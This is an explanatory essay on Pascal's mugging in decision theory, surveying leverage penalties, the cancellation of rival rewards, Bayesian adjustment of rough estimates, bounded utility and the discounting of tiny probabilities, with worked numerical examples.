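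Ord would rather change the arithmetic than cap utility. He replaces the single value "infinity" with the hyperreal numbers, which add many infinite and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. A half chance of playing the St Petersburg game is then worth exactly half as much as playing it for certain. But the answer can depend on the order in which one adds the terms. For sums that swing between ever larger gains and losses, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, even the sign can depend on an arbitrary choice in how the hyperreals are constructed. An agent with utilities unbounded in both directions could easily face such sums. The method also doesn't help Pascal, because his mugger's offer is finite.

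### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's 2007 post by suggesting a different starting probability. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he proposed that states of the world in which many people are hurt have little correlation with what a random person claims to be able to cause. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky develops the idea into a leverage penalty, which reduces a hypothesis's starting probability in proportion to the number of people you alone could affect if it were true.

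The rationale is that if one person's decision settles the fate of N people, only one of them can be in that position. Someone who knows only that they belong to the group should therefore assign a probability of 1 in N to being the one who decides. Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event and up to ten decisions to settle any one person's fate. This raises the maximum probability to 100 in N, which makes no practical difference when N is 3^^^3.

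The penalty makes credence fall as fast as the promise grows, which is what Pascal needs to reject premise 4. Unlike the formulas that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal invents on the spot, the penalty has a justification independent of his wish to keep his money.

It is less clear how far the reason extends. Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal himself, so there are no other people to count. Yudkowsky says the argument also works for causal nodes, meaning points in a network of causes and effects, so one might count days instead. If Pascal lived 10¹⁸ days, he would decide whether to have the rest on only one of them. But a mugger could promise a single moment of pleasure N times as intense as any ordinary one. Unless such a moment needs something like N separate parts, there is nothing to count when setting the penalty.

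Yudkowsky's 2013 mugger makes an offer instead of a threat. He calls himself a Matrix Lord, someone who runs our world as a computer simulation, and says he will save N lives for five dollars. His listener gives this a starting probability of 1/N and is unmoved. Then a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. That morning the listener would have put the chance of seeing such a thing at less than one in a billion, and he would expect it if the mugger were telling the truth. The evidence therefore multiplies his credence by at least a billion:

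Expected lives saved = 10⁹ × (1/N) × N = 10⁹

The N cancels out of the expected value, so the mugger gains nothing by promising a larger number. Only better evidence makes his offer more attractive. The listener thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he pays because five dollars is a good price for an expected billion lives.

### Being an Earthling

A penalty this severe might also seem to rule out ordinary large-scale effects. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the climate will affect billions or trillions of future people, so we would have to start out believing that humanity had at most a one-in-billions chance of doing anything about global warming.

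This is less damaging than it sounds, because evidence can raise a low starting probability. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who tosses a coin twenty times ends up believing in a particular sequence whose starting probability was about one in a million. For forty tosses, the starting probability is about one in a trillion.

He works through a much larger case. The part of the universe we could reach contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and he supposes, very loosely, that a civilisation spreading out from Earth could turn them into 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, for a century or less each. If their choices determine whether that future happens, they are in a highly privileged position, and the chance that a randomly chosen century of life belongs to one of them is 10¹¹/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁹. Allowing ten decisions per fate raises the starting probability to about 10⁻⁶⁸.

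Making up for a factor of about 10⁶⁸, or 2²²⁶, takes 226 bits of evidence. Human eyes send the brain something like a megabit per second, but that figure alone proves little, because most of what we see would look the same under many rival hypotheses. The strength of the evidence depends on how rare the experience is. If only people on the early Earth have experiences like ours, looking around an ordinary room is enough to show that we are among them.

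The calculation assumes those experiences are accurate. If 10²⁰ simulated people had the same experience for every real one, each person would have to spread their credence among them, which would shrink their expected influence on the future. Yudkowsky notes that this influence might still be large because the starting figure was so big. He also considers someone who believes she is one of about 10,000 people who will make a major contribution to saving that future. Being one of 10,000 among 10¹¹ humans multiplies the improbability by only ten million, which is small beside the factor of 10⁶⁸ for being an Earthling at all.

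On this view, the penalty allows people to believe they have extraordinary influence, as long as their experiences are correspondingly rare.

### When no evidence is enough

The answer works for 10⁸⁰ but fails for a googolplex. Yudkowsky estimates that nothing a person could observe in a century would favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10²⁶) to 1. He meant this estimate to be absurdly generous. His assumptions of a megabit per second and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit give a limit nearer to 10^(4 × 10¹⁶). Both figures are negligible compared with a googolplex, let alone 3^^^3.

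An agent with a leverage penalty therefore cannot come to believe that it can save a googolplex people. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter novels. In his example, the Muggle sees the sky tear open and accepts that the man in front of him may be a Matrix Lord. The Muggle still remains certain that he will not save a googolplex lives, because a credence of one in a googolplex is in practice as hard to shift as a credence of zero.

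A second example makes the difficulty worse because it involves no mugger or magic. A physicist shows a colleague some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. The colleague works out that, if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. He rejects the equations because they would put people now alive in a position to determine whether a googolplex others ever exist. He finds no fault with the data or the mathematics, and no further observation could change his mind.

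*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises a related problem about infinite universes, a possibility cosmologists take seriously. If there are infinitely many people, everyone could be in a position to affect N others, so the argument that only a few can hold such a position no longer works. Yudkowsky restricts the argument to finite networks of causes and suggests that infinity may be the source of the problem.

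The billion-lives calculation reduces the problem but does not remove it. An agent who uses it acts sensibly when the sky opens, because the tiny credence multiplied by the vast payoff gives a reasonable expected value, but his beliefs are still odd. The colleague in the second scene might work hard to protect the googolplex future that the equations describe, yet bet heavily against those equations if someone offered him a small wager on the next telescope reading.

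Yudkowsky is uneasy about this too. He says that if a portal really opened in the sky, he would pay the mugger and conclude that his original credence had been a mistake. He argues that people with limited computing power cannot work out everything their assumptions imply, so they should sometimes revise a starting probability instead of mechanically updating it. His mugger objects that if seeing the portal would persuade him, imagining it should raise his credence now. Yudkowsky answers that he would have to see the evidence, not just imagine it.

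### Why the penalty needs help

The leverage penalty does not work on its own either. Suppose a listener assigns a probability of exactly 1/N to the claim that five dollars will save N lives. Even without any evidence, the offer is worth one expected life, which is a bargain at five dollars. In another of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the listener offers a penny to save N/500 lives, and the mugger agrees. The mugger can no longer profit by promising more, but he can still profit by lowering the price.

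One could make credence fall faster than the promise grows, so that large offers become worthless. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the mugger could then split up his demand. Instead of asking for $20, he could ask for a penny 2,000 times, each time with a correspondingly smaller promise. An agent might accept every small offer and reject the large one, even though the totals are the same. If credence falls exactly in proportion to the promise, the agent treats the two alike.

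The leverage penalty also does not make expected utility converge. A 1/N chance of saving N lives adds one expected life to the sum, a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives adds another, and so on, so the sum grows without limit, as it does in the St Petersburg game.

Yudkowsky's solution is to apply a complexity penalty as well. If it takes K bits to specify a hypothesis in which you alone can save N people, its contribution to the sum is:

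2⁻ᴷ × (1/N) × N = 2⁻ᴷ

The size of the promise cancels out, leaving only the complexity weight. Under a standard complexity prior, these weights add up to no more than 1, so the sum converges. This avoids de Blanc's theorem by violating his second assumption. Short programs can describe numbers that outgrow every computable function, so dividing by those numbers produces probabilities with no computable lower bound.

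The extra penalty also lowers the result of the first calculation. If the mugger's story takes 100 bits to specify, the expected number of lives saved after a billion-to-one sign in the sky falls from a billion to about 10⁻²¹, and the listener should keep his five dollars until he sees more evidence. The mugger can still provide that evidence, since a hundred coin tosses supply 100 bits, provided that hallucination and trickery do not explain his signs equally well.

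Because the penalty concerns belief, Yudkowsky asks what the world would have to be like for its probabilities to be right. The only answer he can find is that every computable universe exists and has a share of reality that depends on the length of its program. Everything inside a universe then divides up that universe's share. He calls this share "magical reality fluid", a silly name meant to remind him how confused he is about it. He says he cannot think of a better starting probability, but describes the proposal as "both recent and weak even by my standards".

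### Two replies from 2017

Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that nobody holds the credences the leverage penalty requires. Suppose the mugger has given overwhelming evidence of his powers, and then mentions that if he is telling the truth about the N lives, some unlikely claim X is also true. Later a third party offers you a bet on X at good odds. Most people would think the mugger had told them something useful, but someone who applied the penalty would not, because he would still consider the mugger's story practically impossible.

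Mennen also rejects Yudkowsky's answer about imagined evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10⁻¹² chance that you will see the sky open, and that if you did, you would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling the truth. Then your credence in him must already be at least 10⁻¹⁵, the product of the two probabilities. Yudkowsky appeals to limited computing power, but someone who has thought the scenario through has already done the computing. This seems right, and it means you cannot consistently accept the penalty now while knowing that you would abandon it on seeing the evidence.

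His last objection concerns ideal reasoners, who have no such limits. In his example, there are N copies of you, and a Matrix Lord approaches one of them in disguise, offers no evidence, and kills all the others if that one refuses to pay. The copies think alike, so a policy of paying saves almost N lives whichever copy he approaches. You don't have to be the chosen copy for the policy to have this effect, so the leverage penalty does not reduce the hypothesis's probability to 1/N. Mennen concludes that people refuse the mugger because their utility functions are bounded, whatever they say about probabilities.

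Zvi Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, agrees that the penalty is "a crude hack" but does not want to rely on a ceiling. He says he would refuse the mugger, even though he thinks the man's chance of being a Matrix Lord is far better than five in a googolplex, because a policy of paying people who make large claims encourages more people to make them. He compares this to robbers, who carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint and would carry bananas if people paid when robbers pointed those. He would pay once the sky opens, because anyone who can open the sky has easier ways to get five dollars, so a policy of paying in such cases does not attract frauds.

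One reader replied that these losses are all of ordinary size. If the lives are worth what the mugger says and the credence is not tiny enough to offset them, being robbed every day for life is a small loss by comparison. This follows from the arithmetic, since a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs any loss that could occur within the visible universe.

One of Mowshowitz's answers is that his policy also affects what similar agents do in other worlds, perhaps including the Matrix Lords' own, so astronomical stakes may also favor it. Another is that, before he meets a mugger, his credence in meeting a genuine one who offers a googolplex of utility without evidence is low enough to offset the promise. This answer restores much of the penalty he set out to replace.

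Mowshowitz proposes splitting the penalty into two parts. The first is to carefully apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, since claims to extraordinary influence usually deserve a heavy discount. The second is not to reward people merely for saying larger numbers. He would care much more about a project if a calculation he could check showed that it would save 20,000 birds instead of 2,000, but he would give far less weight to the same figure if a pamphlet designer had made it up.

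## Doubting the mugger: testimony, rival possibilities and error

A leverage penalty lets Pascal refuse large promises, but only if he adopts an unusual starting probability. Hiller and Hasan think he can refuse without that assumption, while keeping expected utility and an unbounded utility function. Before giving their own answer, they have Pascal try a more obvious defence, which fails.

### Pascal's declining credence

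In their dialogue, Pascal won't say how likely the mugger is to keep "any promise", because whoever names a number second can always name a bigger one. Instead he gives a formula for the chance that the mugger would deliver x days of bliss if he promised them:

P(x) = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The chance of getting a single promised day is about one in a billion. For large x, the credence in a promise of x days is roughly inversely proportional to x, so the promise's expected value, x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), is always below a millionth of a util.

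The mugger has not yet said how much he will promise, so Pascal has to guess that too. He puts the chance of a promise of one day at 1/2, two days at 1/4, three days at 1/8, and so on. The expected value of handing over the wallet is then:

Σ (1/2ˣ) × x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹ utils

This is far less than the wallet is worth, so Pascal keeps the wallet. (The dialogue gives half this figure, but the argument works with either.)

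The mugger then introduces his boss. Whenever he would promise x days, she arranges for 2ˣ colleagues to make the same promise silently, and each of them is as likely to deliver as he is. The 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ in Pascal's sum:

Σ x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

The terms now rise towards a millionth instead of shrinking, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal objects that the story about the colleagues has only a one in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but an infinite sum divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

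He can bring the sum back under control by replacing x with 2ˣ in the denominator of his formula. If he also gives the colleagues a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being real, the deal is worth about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ utils. But he has no independent reason for the new formula, and he concludes that he has four options, all of them bad:

1. He can state a credence that stays above some positive floor for every promise, and the mugger will promise enough to overcome it.
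2. He can let his credence fall as fast as the promise grows, and the colleagues will turn the deal into something like a St Petersburg game, with infinite expected value.
3. He can let his credence fall exponentially faster than the promise grows and revise it whenever the mugger describes greater powers, which is ad hoc.
4. He can refuse to give any credences, which is also ad hoc and makes him wonder whether he can assign probabilities to anything.

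Pascal gives up on the second option too easily. The colleagues raise the total on offer from x days to roughly x × 2ˣ, but he applies his formula to each colleague's share separately. If he applied it to the total, every package of promises would be worth less than a millionth of a util, and so would any weighted average of packages. He could then keep his formula, though he would still need to justify it.

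### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan's own answer is the stranger's suggestion that a possible reward for refusing cancels the mugger's reward. This answer does not depend on finding such a reason. They call a possibility decision-theoretically salient once an agent has included it in the calculation. The mugger tricks the agent by making one remote reward salient and leaving out its counterparts.

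The stranger argues that Pascal can ignore the remote outcomes of paying and refusing because they can be paired off, with equal probabilities and equal rewards. A particular fantastic outcome can still be more likely under one choice than the other. For example, the wallet is more likely to grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if the mugger takes it home than if Pascal keeps it. But if Pascal keeps it, it is just as likely to land in Pascal's sink as it would have been to land in the mugger's.

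This differs from probability discounting. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal still counts the slight risk that one car journey will make the climate worse, because the chance that it will make the climate better is smaller. The mugger objects that anyone can divide a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and each possibility has a negligible probability. The stranger answers that each is more likely if Pascal stays put than if he steps away, so they don't cancel out. A simple threshold rule has more trouble with this case.

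Yudkowsky had already considered cancellation in 2007 and rejected it. A reader of his post suggested that typing QWERTYUIOP might destroy the universe or save it, and that with no evidence either way the two possibilities were exactly equally likely. Yudkowsky replied that these are different scenarios, and that under a complexity prior the probability of each depends on the programs that produce it, so an exact match would be a coincidence. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a difference in probability of 2 to the power of minus a googolplex would settle the choice.

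Another reader argued that paying the mugger might cause the deaths rather than prevent them. Yudkowsky answered that it would be just as bad if this possibility outweighed the mugger's claim, because his imagined AI would keep its five dollars but still act on remote scenarios about magic.

Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that some of these possibilities may be more likely than others "in some objective sense". He says only that Pascal has no reason to give one set a greater total expected value. That seems true, but cancellation requires a reason to think the two totals are equal, and lacking a reason to think one is larger doesn't provide that. Someone as ignorant as Pascal arguably has no view about which act has the higher expected utility. In that case the theory requires him neither to pay nor to refuse.

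Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) makes a related point about predictions of the far future. People can always think up more low-probability, high-stakes claims, so a contest over who can name more of them never ends. One of its examples is the hypothesis that a dictator named Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time. One could reply by inventing a benevolent Darryl to balance her, but it is better to argue that both are implausible and compare how implausible they are. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell responded that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible, and that neither side can treat its own starting credences as the default.

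Pascal has to compare the mugger's promise with the possibility that an unknown benefactor, who has promised nothing, might reward him for refusing.

### What the request is evidence for

Bayes' rule shows how much the mugger's word should count. In terms of odds, it is:

P(powers | request) / P(no powers | request) = [P(powers) / P(no powers)] × [P(request | powers) / P(request | no powers)]

The first bracket is the odds, before the mugger asks for the wallet, that he has great powers. The second is the probability that he would ask if he had them, divided by the probability that he would ask if he didn't. If the second bracket is below 1, the request lowers Pascal's credence that the mugger has the powers.

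Hiller and Hasan think a being who can hand out quadrillions of days of bliss is much less likely than an ordinary stranger to try this trick, because such a being has far less use for 10 livres than a thief does. Suppose one ordinary stranger in 10,000 would try it in a dark alley, but only one in a million beings with such powers would. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 1/100, so a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the powers falls to 10⁻¹⁸. On this view, claiming such powers while asking for a wallet is evidence that the mugger lacks them.

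The request for money makes the mugger less credible but doesn't stop him, because the loss of credibility does not keep growing as he promises more. A being who can grant 10⁴⁰ days of bliss needs 10 livres only slightly less than one who can grant 10²⁰ days. If the request divides Pascal's credence by 100, the mugger can offset this by promising 100 times as many days.

Pascal's choice depends on how much more likely he is to get the reward by paying than by refusing. The mugger's request can increase that difference even while it lowers Pascal's credence that the mugger has powers. Before the mugger spoke, Pascal had no reason to think that a hidden Operator of the Seventh Dimension would favour people who gave away their wallets. Suppose he now has a credence of 10⁻¹⁸ that the mugger has these powers, and thinks an Operator who has made this offer is 60% likely to reward him only if he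 pays and 40% likely to reward him only if he refuses. The difference in probability is 0.2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so a promise of 10²⁰ days makes paying better by 20 utils, minus the one util for the wallet.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued over this too. One said the threat makes the deaths more likely if you refuse, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replied that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person, so what we know about people may not apply to him. And if he is an ordinary person, he has begun the conversation with an outrageous lie for profit. A third thought the threat must be some evidence, but perhaps too weak to matter much, and Yudkowsky answered that "nothing could possibly be that weak."

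He is right when 3^^^^3 lives are at stake and a complexity prior sets the credences. It is easy to believe that the words of a being who can rewrite the laws of nature, yet asks for a wallet, are very weak evidence of which act it will reward, but to preserve the balance, Hiller and Hasan would have to say that they are no evidence at all.

### Correcting a rough estimate

Pascal's credence is a rough guess, and he multiplies it by an enormous number. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a correction for estimates of this kind in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objects to people treating a shaky estimate of an act's value as its expected value, not to maximising expected value.

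He illustrates this with restaurant reviews. A new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more. The website BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same adjustment would give the new restaurant a score of about 3.97 and the older one about 4.70.

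Karnofsky applies a more general version, with mathematics by Dario Amodei, to charities and muggers. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how much good an act does, formed before seeing any estimate. The agent then combines the prior with the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance (its standard deviation squared), so that the less certain one counts for less.

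Suppose experience gives Pascal a normal, bell-shaped prior for the value of his acts, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody estimates that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The prior has a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/X²:

Adjusted value = (1 × 0 + (1/X²) × X) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (1 + X²)

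An estimate of 1 gives an adjusted value of 0.5, an estimate of 10 gives about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 gives about 0.01. Above 1, larger claims are worth less, so the mugger weakens his own case by promising more. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of giving a wild estimate a 0.01% chance of being right. Under that practice, an act with an estimated value of X is worth 0.0001X, which still grows with X even though the discount looks cautious.

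### How fast the prior falls

The result depends on the tails of the prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to values far from the average. A normal distribution has extremely thin tails. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that a normal prior's density ten standard deviations from the mean is only about 10⁻²² of its peak. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 favours a true value of 10 over a true value of 0 by a factor of only about 1.65, which is far too weak to overcome such a prior.

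The reply gives a simpler example. A donor thinks an imaginary invention, the metawidget, has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. An analysis then puts its value at 100. Such analyses are right half the time and otherwise give one of the three values at random, so this result is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as it is if the true value is 0 or 1. The chance that the invention is worth 100 rises to about 0.04%, and the expected value is only 0.54.

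So the donor is right to disregard most of the estimate. But if the best outcome had been worth 1,000,000 with the same starting probability, it would have added about 400 to the expected value. The correction therefore protects the donor only if starting probabilities fall fast enough as the values grow.

Karnofsky accepts this, and in a passage quoted in the reply he says the crucial question is whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. Suppose an act has a 1/Xᵃ chance of being worth at least X utils. If a is 1.5, the chance of getting at least 10¹⁸ utils is 10⁻²⁷, and a prize of that size adds only a billionth of a util to the expected value. If a is 0.5, the chance is 10⁻⁹ and the same prize adds a billion utils. A complexity prior behaves more like the second case, since it gives numbers such as 3^^^3 much more probability than 1/3^^^3.

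Karnofsky's adjustment is therefore another way of rejecting premise 4, the claim that credence falls more slowly than the promise grows. His independent reason is what we have learned from a lifetime of ordinary acts about how much good an act does. Toby Ord, commenting on the post, agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but said the mugger's case follows neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed).

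Experience also seems too narrow a basis for the prior Karnofsky needs. The reply cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. A normal prior gives a charity less than one chance in hundreds of billions of being seven standard deviations above the median. The reply also compares Karnofsky's reasoning to that of someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. That person may reasonably expect the first swan they see in the southern hemisphere to be white, but shouldn't put the chance of another colour at one in a million.

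The reply then describes a coin that always lands heads if humanity is in danger of losing an astronomically valuable future and can prevent that loss, and is fair otherwise. A few dozen heads in a row would persuade most people. Under Karnofsky's normal prior, it would take more than 7,000 heads to make a true value of 100 as credible as a true value of 0, so people who would change their minds sooner do not have that prior.

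Karnofsky says he is more confident in his intuitions than in the formula, and he doubts that anyone can usefully write down the right prior for charities. He advises asking for more evidence when someone asks for a larger sacrifice, and preferring claims supported by several unrelated lines of argument. This is sensible advice for donors, but Pascal cannot use it to determine how small a credence to give to a promise of 3^^^3 days.

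### Planning for one's own mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) asks whether Pascal can protect himself by planning for his own errors about probability. In this sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal has already lost his wallet, and his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of similar muggers is working the streets. Pascal decides to choose a plan now and stick to it.

Arnauld starts with a simple model in which half the muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, given how they look, and the other half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal cannot tell them apart, so his estimate is equally likely to be the high or the low figure whichever kind he meets. Whatever he guesses, the true average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger hears Pascal's estimate and offers enough days to make the deal look worth 1.5 utils, compared with 1 util for the wallet.

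| Pascal's estimate | Days offered | Apparent value | Value allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 utils | 0.75 utils |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 utils | 7,500 utils |

If Pascal finds the mugger relatively trustworthy, he should plan to refuse, because he has probably overestimated the chance that the mugger will deliver. If the mugger strikes him as especially dishonest, he should plan to pay, because he has probably underestimated that chance and the mugger has offered far more days to compensate. Pascal finds this bizarre, but it follows from the model. The correction only halves the value of offers to the trusting Pascal, so Bostrom's offer is still worth about 50 utils, down from the 100 it seemed to be worth.

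Pascal objects that someone who knows his guesses are worthless should ignore them and keep his credence at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Arnauld agrees about such a person, but real people have some ability to judge honesty. They should therefore adjust their credences somewhat when they meet a mugger, and they can misjudge how far.

Arnauld's second model measures errors in log odds, where each step of 1 changes a tiny probability by a factor of ten. Pascal is as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low, so his estimates, measured as ordinary probabilities, are too high on average. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value. Arnauld considers this a principled reason to scale down estimates of very small probabilities.

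He supposes that the true chances centre on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two factors of ten, and that Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three. He says Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, which would be enough to reject an offer of a hundredfold return, but the model does not give this result. By Bayes' rule, the estimate gets a weight of 4/13 and the prior 9/13, which puts the median of Pascal's revised distribution at about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸. The distribution is still wide, and its upper end raises the average chance to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Pascal should therefore multiply his estimate by 2.6, which makes the offer more attractive.

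The mistake is easy to make because, if the true chance is fixed, Pascal's guesses are too high on average. But when he meets a mugger, he knows only his guess, so he has to average over all the true chances that could have produced it. With these numbers, he should reduce only estimates above about 4 × 10⁻¹². He should multiply his estimate for Bostrom's mugger, 10⁻¹⁶, by about 1,500.

Even after discounting by a factor of 225, Russell's Pascal would accept a thousandfold return. Arnauld admits that any such discount is finite, so some offer will always overcome it. Karnofsky's discount grows with the size of the claim, because his prior covers the value of the act itself. Russell's discount depends only on Pascal's probability estimate, so the mugger can promise more once he has heard that estimate.

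Arnauld thinks the correction could matter more to donors choosing between well-understood help, such as nets that protect children from fevers, and a speculative project that might help far more people. No one there is raising the stakes to overcome the donor's doubts, so discounting the estimate by a factor of a few hundred could change the decision. The donor would first have to know what kinds of mistakes they tend to make, because under the same model, some mistakes call for raising an estimate instead of lowering it.

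## Capping utility or ignoring tiny probabilities

Pascal could instead keep his credence at one in 10 quadrillion and change how much such an unlikely outcome can count in his decision.

### A ceiling on utility

One response is to reject premise 2 and cap utility. If the credence in the mugger's promise is 10⁻¹⁶, a cap of M utils limits the promise's expected value to M × 10⁻¹⁶ utils, so it can justify giving up a wallet worth 1 util only if M is above 10¹⁶.

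Utility can approach the ceiling gradually. One formula that does this, for n happy days, is:

U(n) = M × n / (n + M)

If M is 1,000,000, the first happy day is worth almost exactly 1 util, a million days are worth 500,000, and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days are worth just under 1,000,000. At Pascal's credence, the mugger's offer has an expected value of about 10⁻¹⁰ utils, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

Two readers of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online post about the mugging, argued over whether a ceiling on utility would distort ordinary choices. One imagined a choice between a button that cures 1,000,001 people of cancer and another that cures 1,000,000 and pays a dollar, and feared that an agent with a ceiling would take the dollar. The other replied that the formula for the ceiling applies to whole outcomes, so it only changes choices between gambles, never which of two certain outcomes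 is better.

Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that bounded utility is the orthodox view in decision theory, because the standard axioms for expected utility require it. Pascal therefore has a reason to cap his utility besides avoiding the mugging, and de Blanc's theorem about sums that never converge gives him another. But neither reason determines how high the cap should be.

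| Ceiling | Limit on what Pascal will pay at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ | Credence above which he can lose the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ utils | 10⁻¹⁰ utils | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹⁶ utils | 1 util | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10²⁰ utils | 10,000 utils | 10⁻²⁰ |

With a ceiling of 10²⁰ utils, the mugger could demand nearly all of the 10,000 happy days that Pascal expects to have left. With a ceiling of 10⁶, a bigger promise would not help him, and he would need better evidence to persuade Pascal that his chance of delivering is above one in a million. He could also switch from promises to threats, as Yudkowsky's stranger does, so Pascal needs a floor on utility as well.

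### What a low ceiling costs

A low ceiling protects Pascal best, but it makes an agent care almost nothing about some very large differences. Suppose a donor applies the same formula to the number of lives she saves, with a ceiling worth a million lives. She would rather save a billion people for certain than take a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number, because the certain billion scores about 999,001 and the gamble always scores less than 999,000.

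Kosonen gives a stranger example, with two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The first creates a large number of happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. The second creates far more happy lives on heads but gives two people headaches on tails. If the donor's formula applies to lives created and the numbers are 10¹⁸ and 10²¹, the extra 999 quintillion lives add only a millionth of a life to her total. That is about half an hour of one person's happiness, so a second afternoon-long headache outweighs them. With a lower limit on utility, a second lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of vast numbers of additional miserable lives.

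The donor's choices can also depend on how well things have already gone. Suppose she is 99% sure that a trillion happy people have already lived, and otherwise thinks there have been none. She must choose between adding another trillion lives if the past was good and adding a hundred lives if it was empty. The extra trillion would raise her total by only half a unit, because it would already be near the ceiling, so the first option is worth about 0.5. The second option gives a 1% chance of a hundred lives, which is worth about 1, so she chooses it.

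Kosonen's own result concerns people who combine a ceiling with an additive theory of value, on which a population is better if it contains more total well-being. She proves that they will sometimes prefer an option that is better for no one and worse for some people. A small case shows how this can happen. Let the ceiling be a million happy days in total, and let a fair coin decide what 1,000 people receive:

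- Under option A, everyone gets 1,000 happy days on heads and none on tails.
- Under option B, half the people get 900 happy days on heads, and the other half get 900 on tails.

Each person has an even chance of a prize under both options, and option A's prize is larger, so A is better for everyone. But A produces either a million days or none, so its expected utility is 250,000. Option B always produces 450,000 days, which has a utility of about 310,000 under the formula. B scores higher because the ceiling makes the second half-million days worth less than the first. With a higher ceiling, the example needs more people to give the same result.

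Pascal can ignore this problem because he counts only his own happy days. It is more serious for donors and governments, who are also more likely to face real choices between safe projects and long shots.

A ceiling also protects them less than it seems to. Tarsney (2026) points out in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that ordinary good deeds lose nearly all their value near the ceiling. Suppose the donor thinks humanity has a 99% chance of a future with 10¹⁵ lives and a 1% chance of no future at all. Saving one life hardly matters to her if the future goes well, so its expected value is only about 0.01 of a life. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth a full life, even with her ceiling. If she put the risk at one in a billion, a reduction of just over one in a quadrillion would outweigh saving a life. A mugger who claims to make the future slightly safer would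 therefore have the most success with someone who already thinks it is very safe.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

Pascal could instead leave his utilities uncapped and ignore the promise because it is so unlikely to be kept. Nicolaus Bernoulli, Daniel's cousin, suggested this approach in the early eighteenth century as an answer to the St Petersburg game. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls".

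Kosonen distinguishes two recent versions of this view. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that a rational agent must treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Nicholas Smith made the weaker claim in 2014 that a rational agent may do so but need not. Smith's claim is enough to defend Pascal's refusal to hand over his wallet, since the mugger has to show that refusing would be irrational. But it gives Pascal no reason to think that paying would be a mistake.

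In the simplest form of probability discounting, the agent assumes that any outcome with a probability below the threshold will not happen, then maximises expected utility over the remaining outcomes. Pascal would then treat losing his wallet as the only possible result of paying.

Proposed thresholds vary widely. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought nobody would worry about. Monton proposes a far lower threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10⁻¹⁶), but allows that reasonable people may choose others.

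Bostrom's Pascal is only just safe under Monton's threshold, because his credence that the mugger will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶, a fifth of the threshold. But he gives the mugger's powers a chance of 10⁻¹⁵, so the mugger can lift that credence above the threshold without any new evidence of magic, by convincing Pascal that a genuine Operator would be more likely than not to keep a promise. The offer Pascal would have ignored is then worth more than 500 utils to him.

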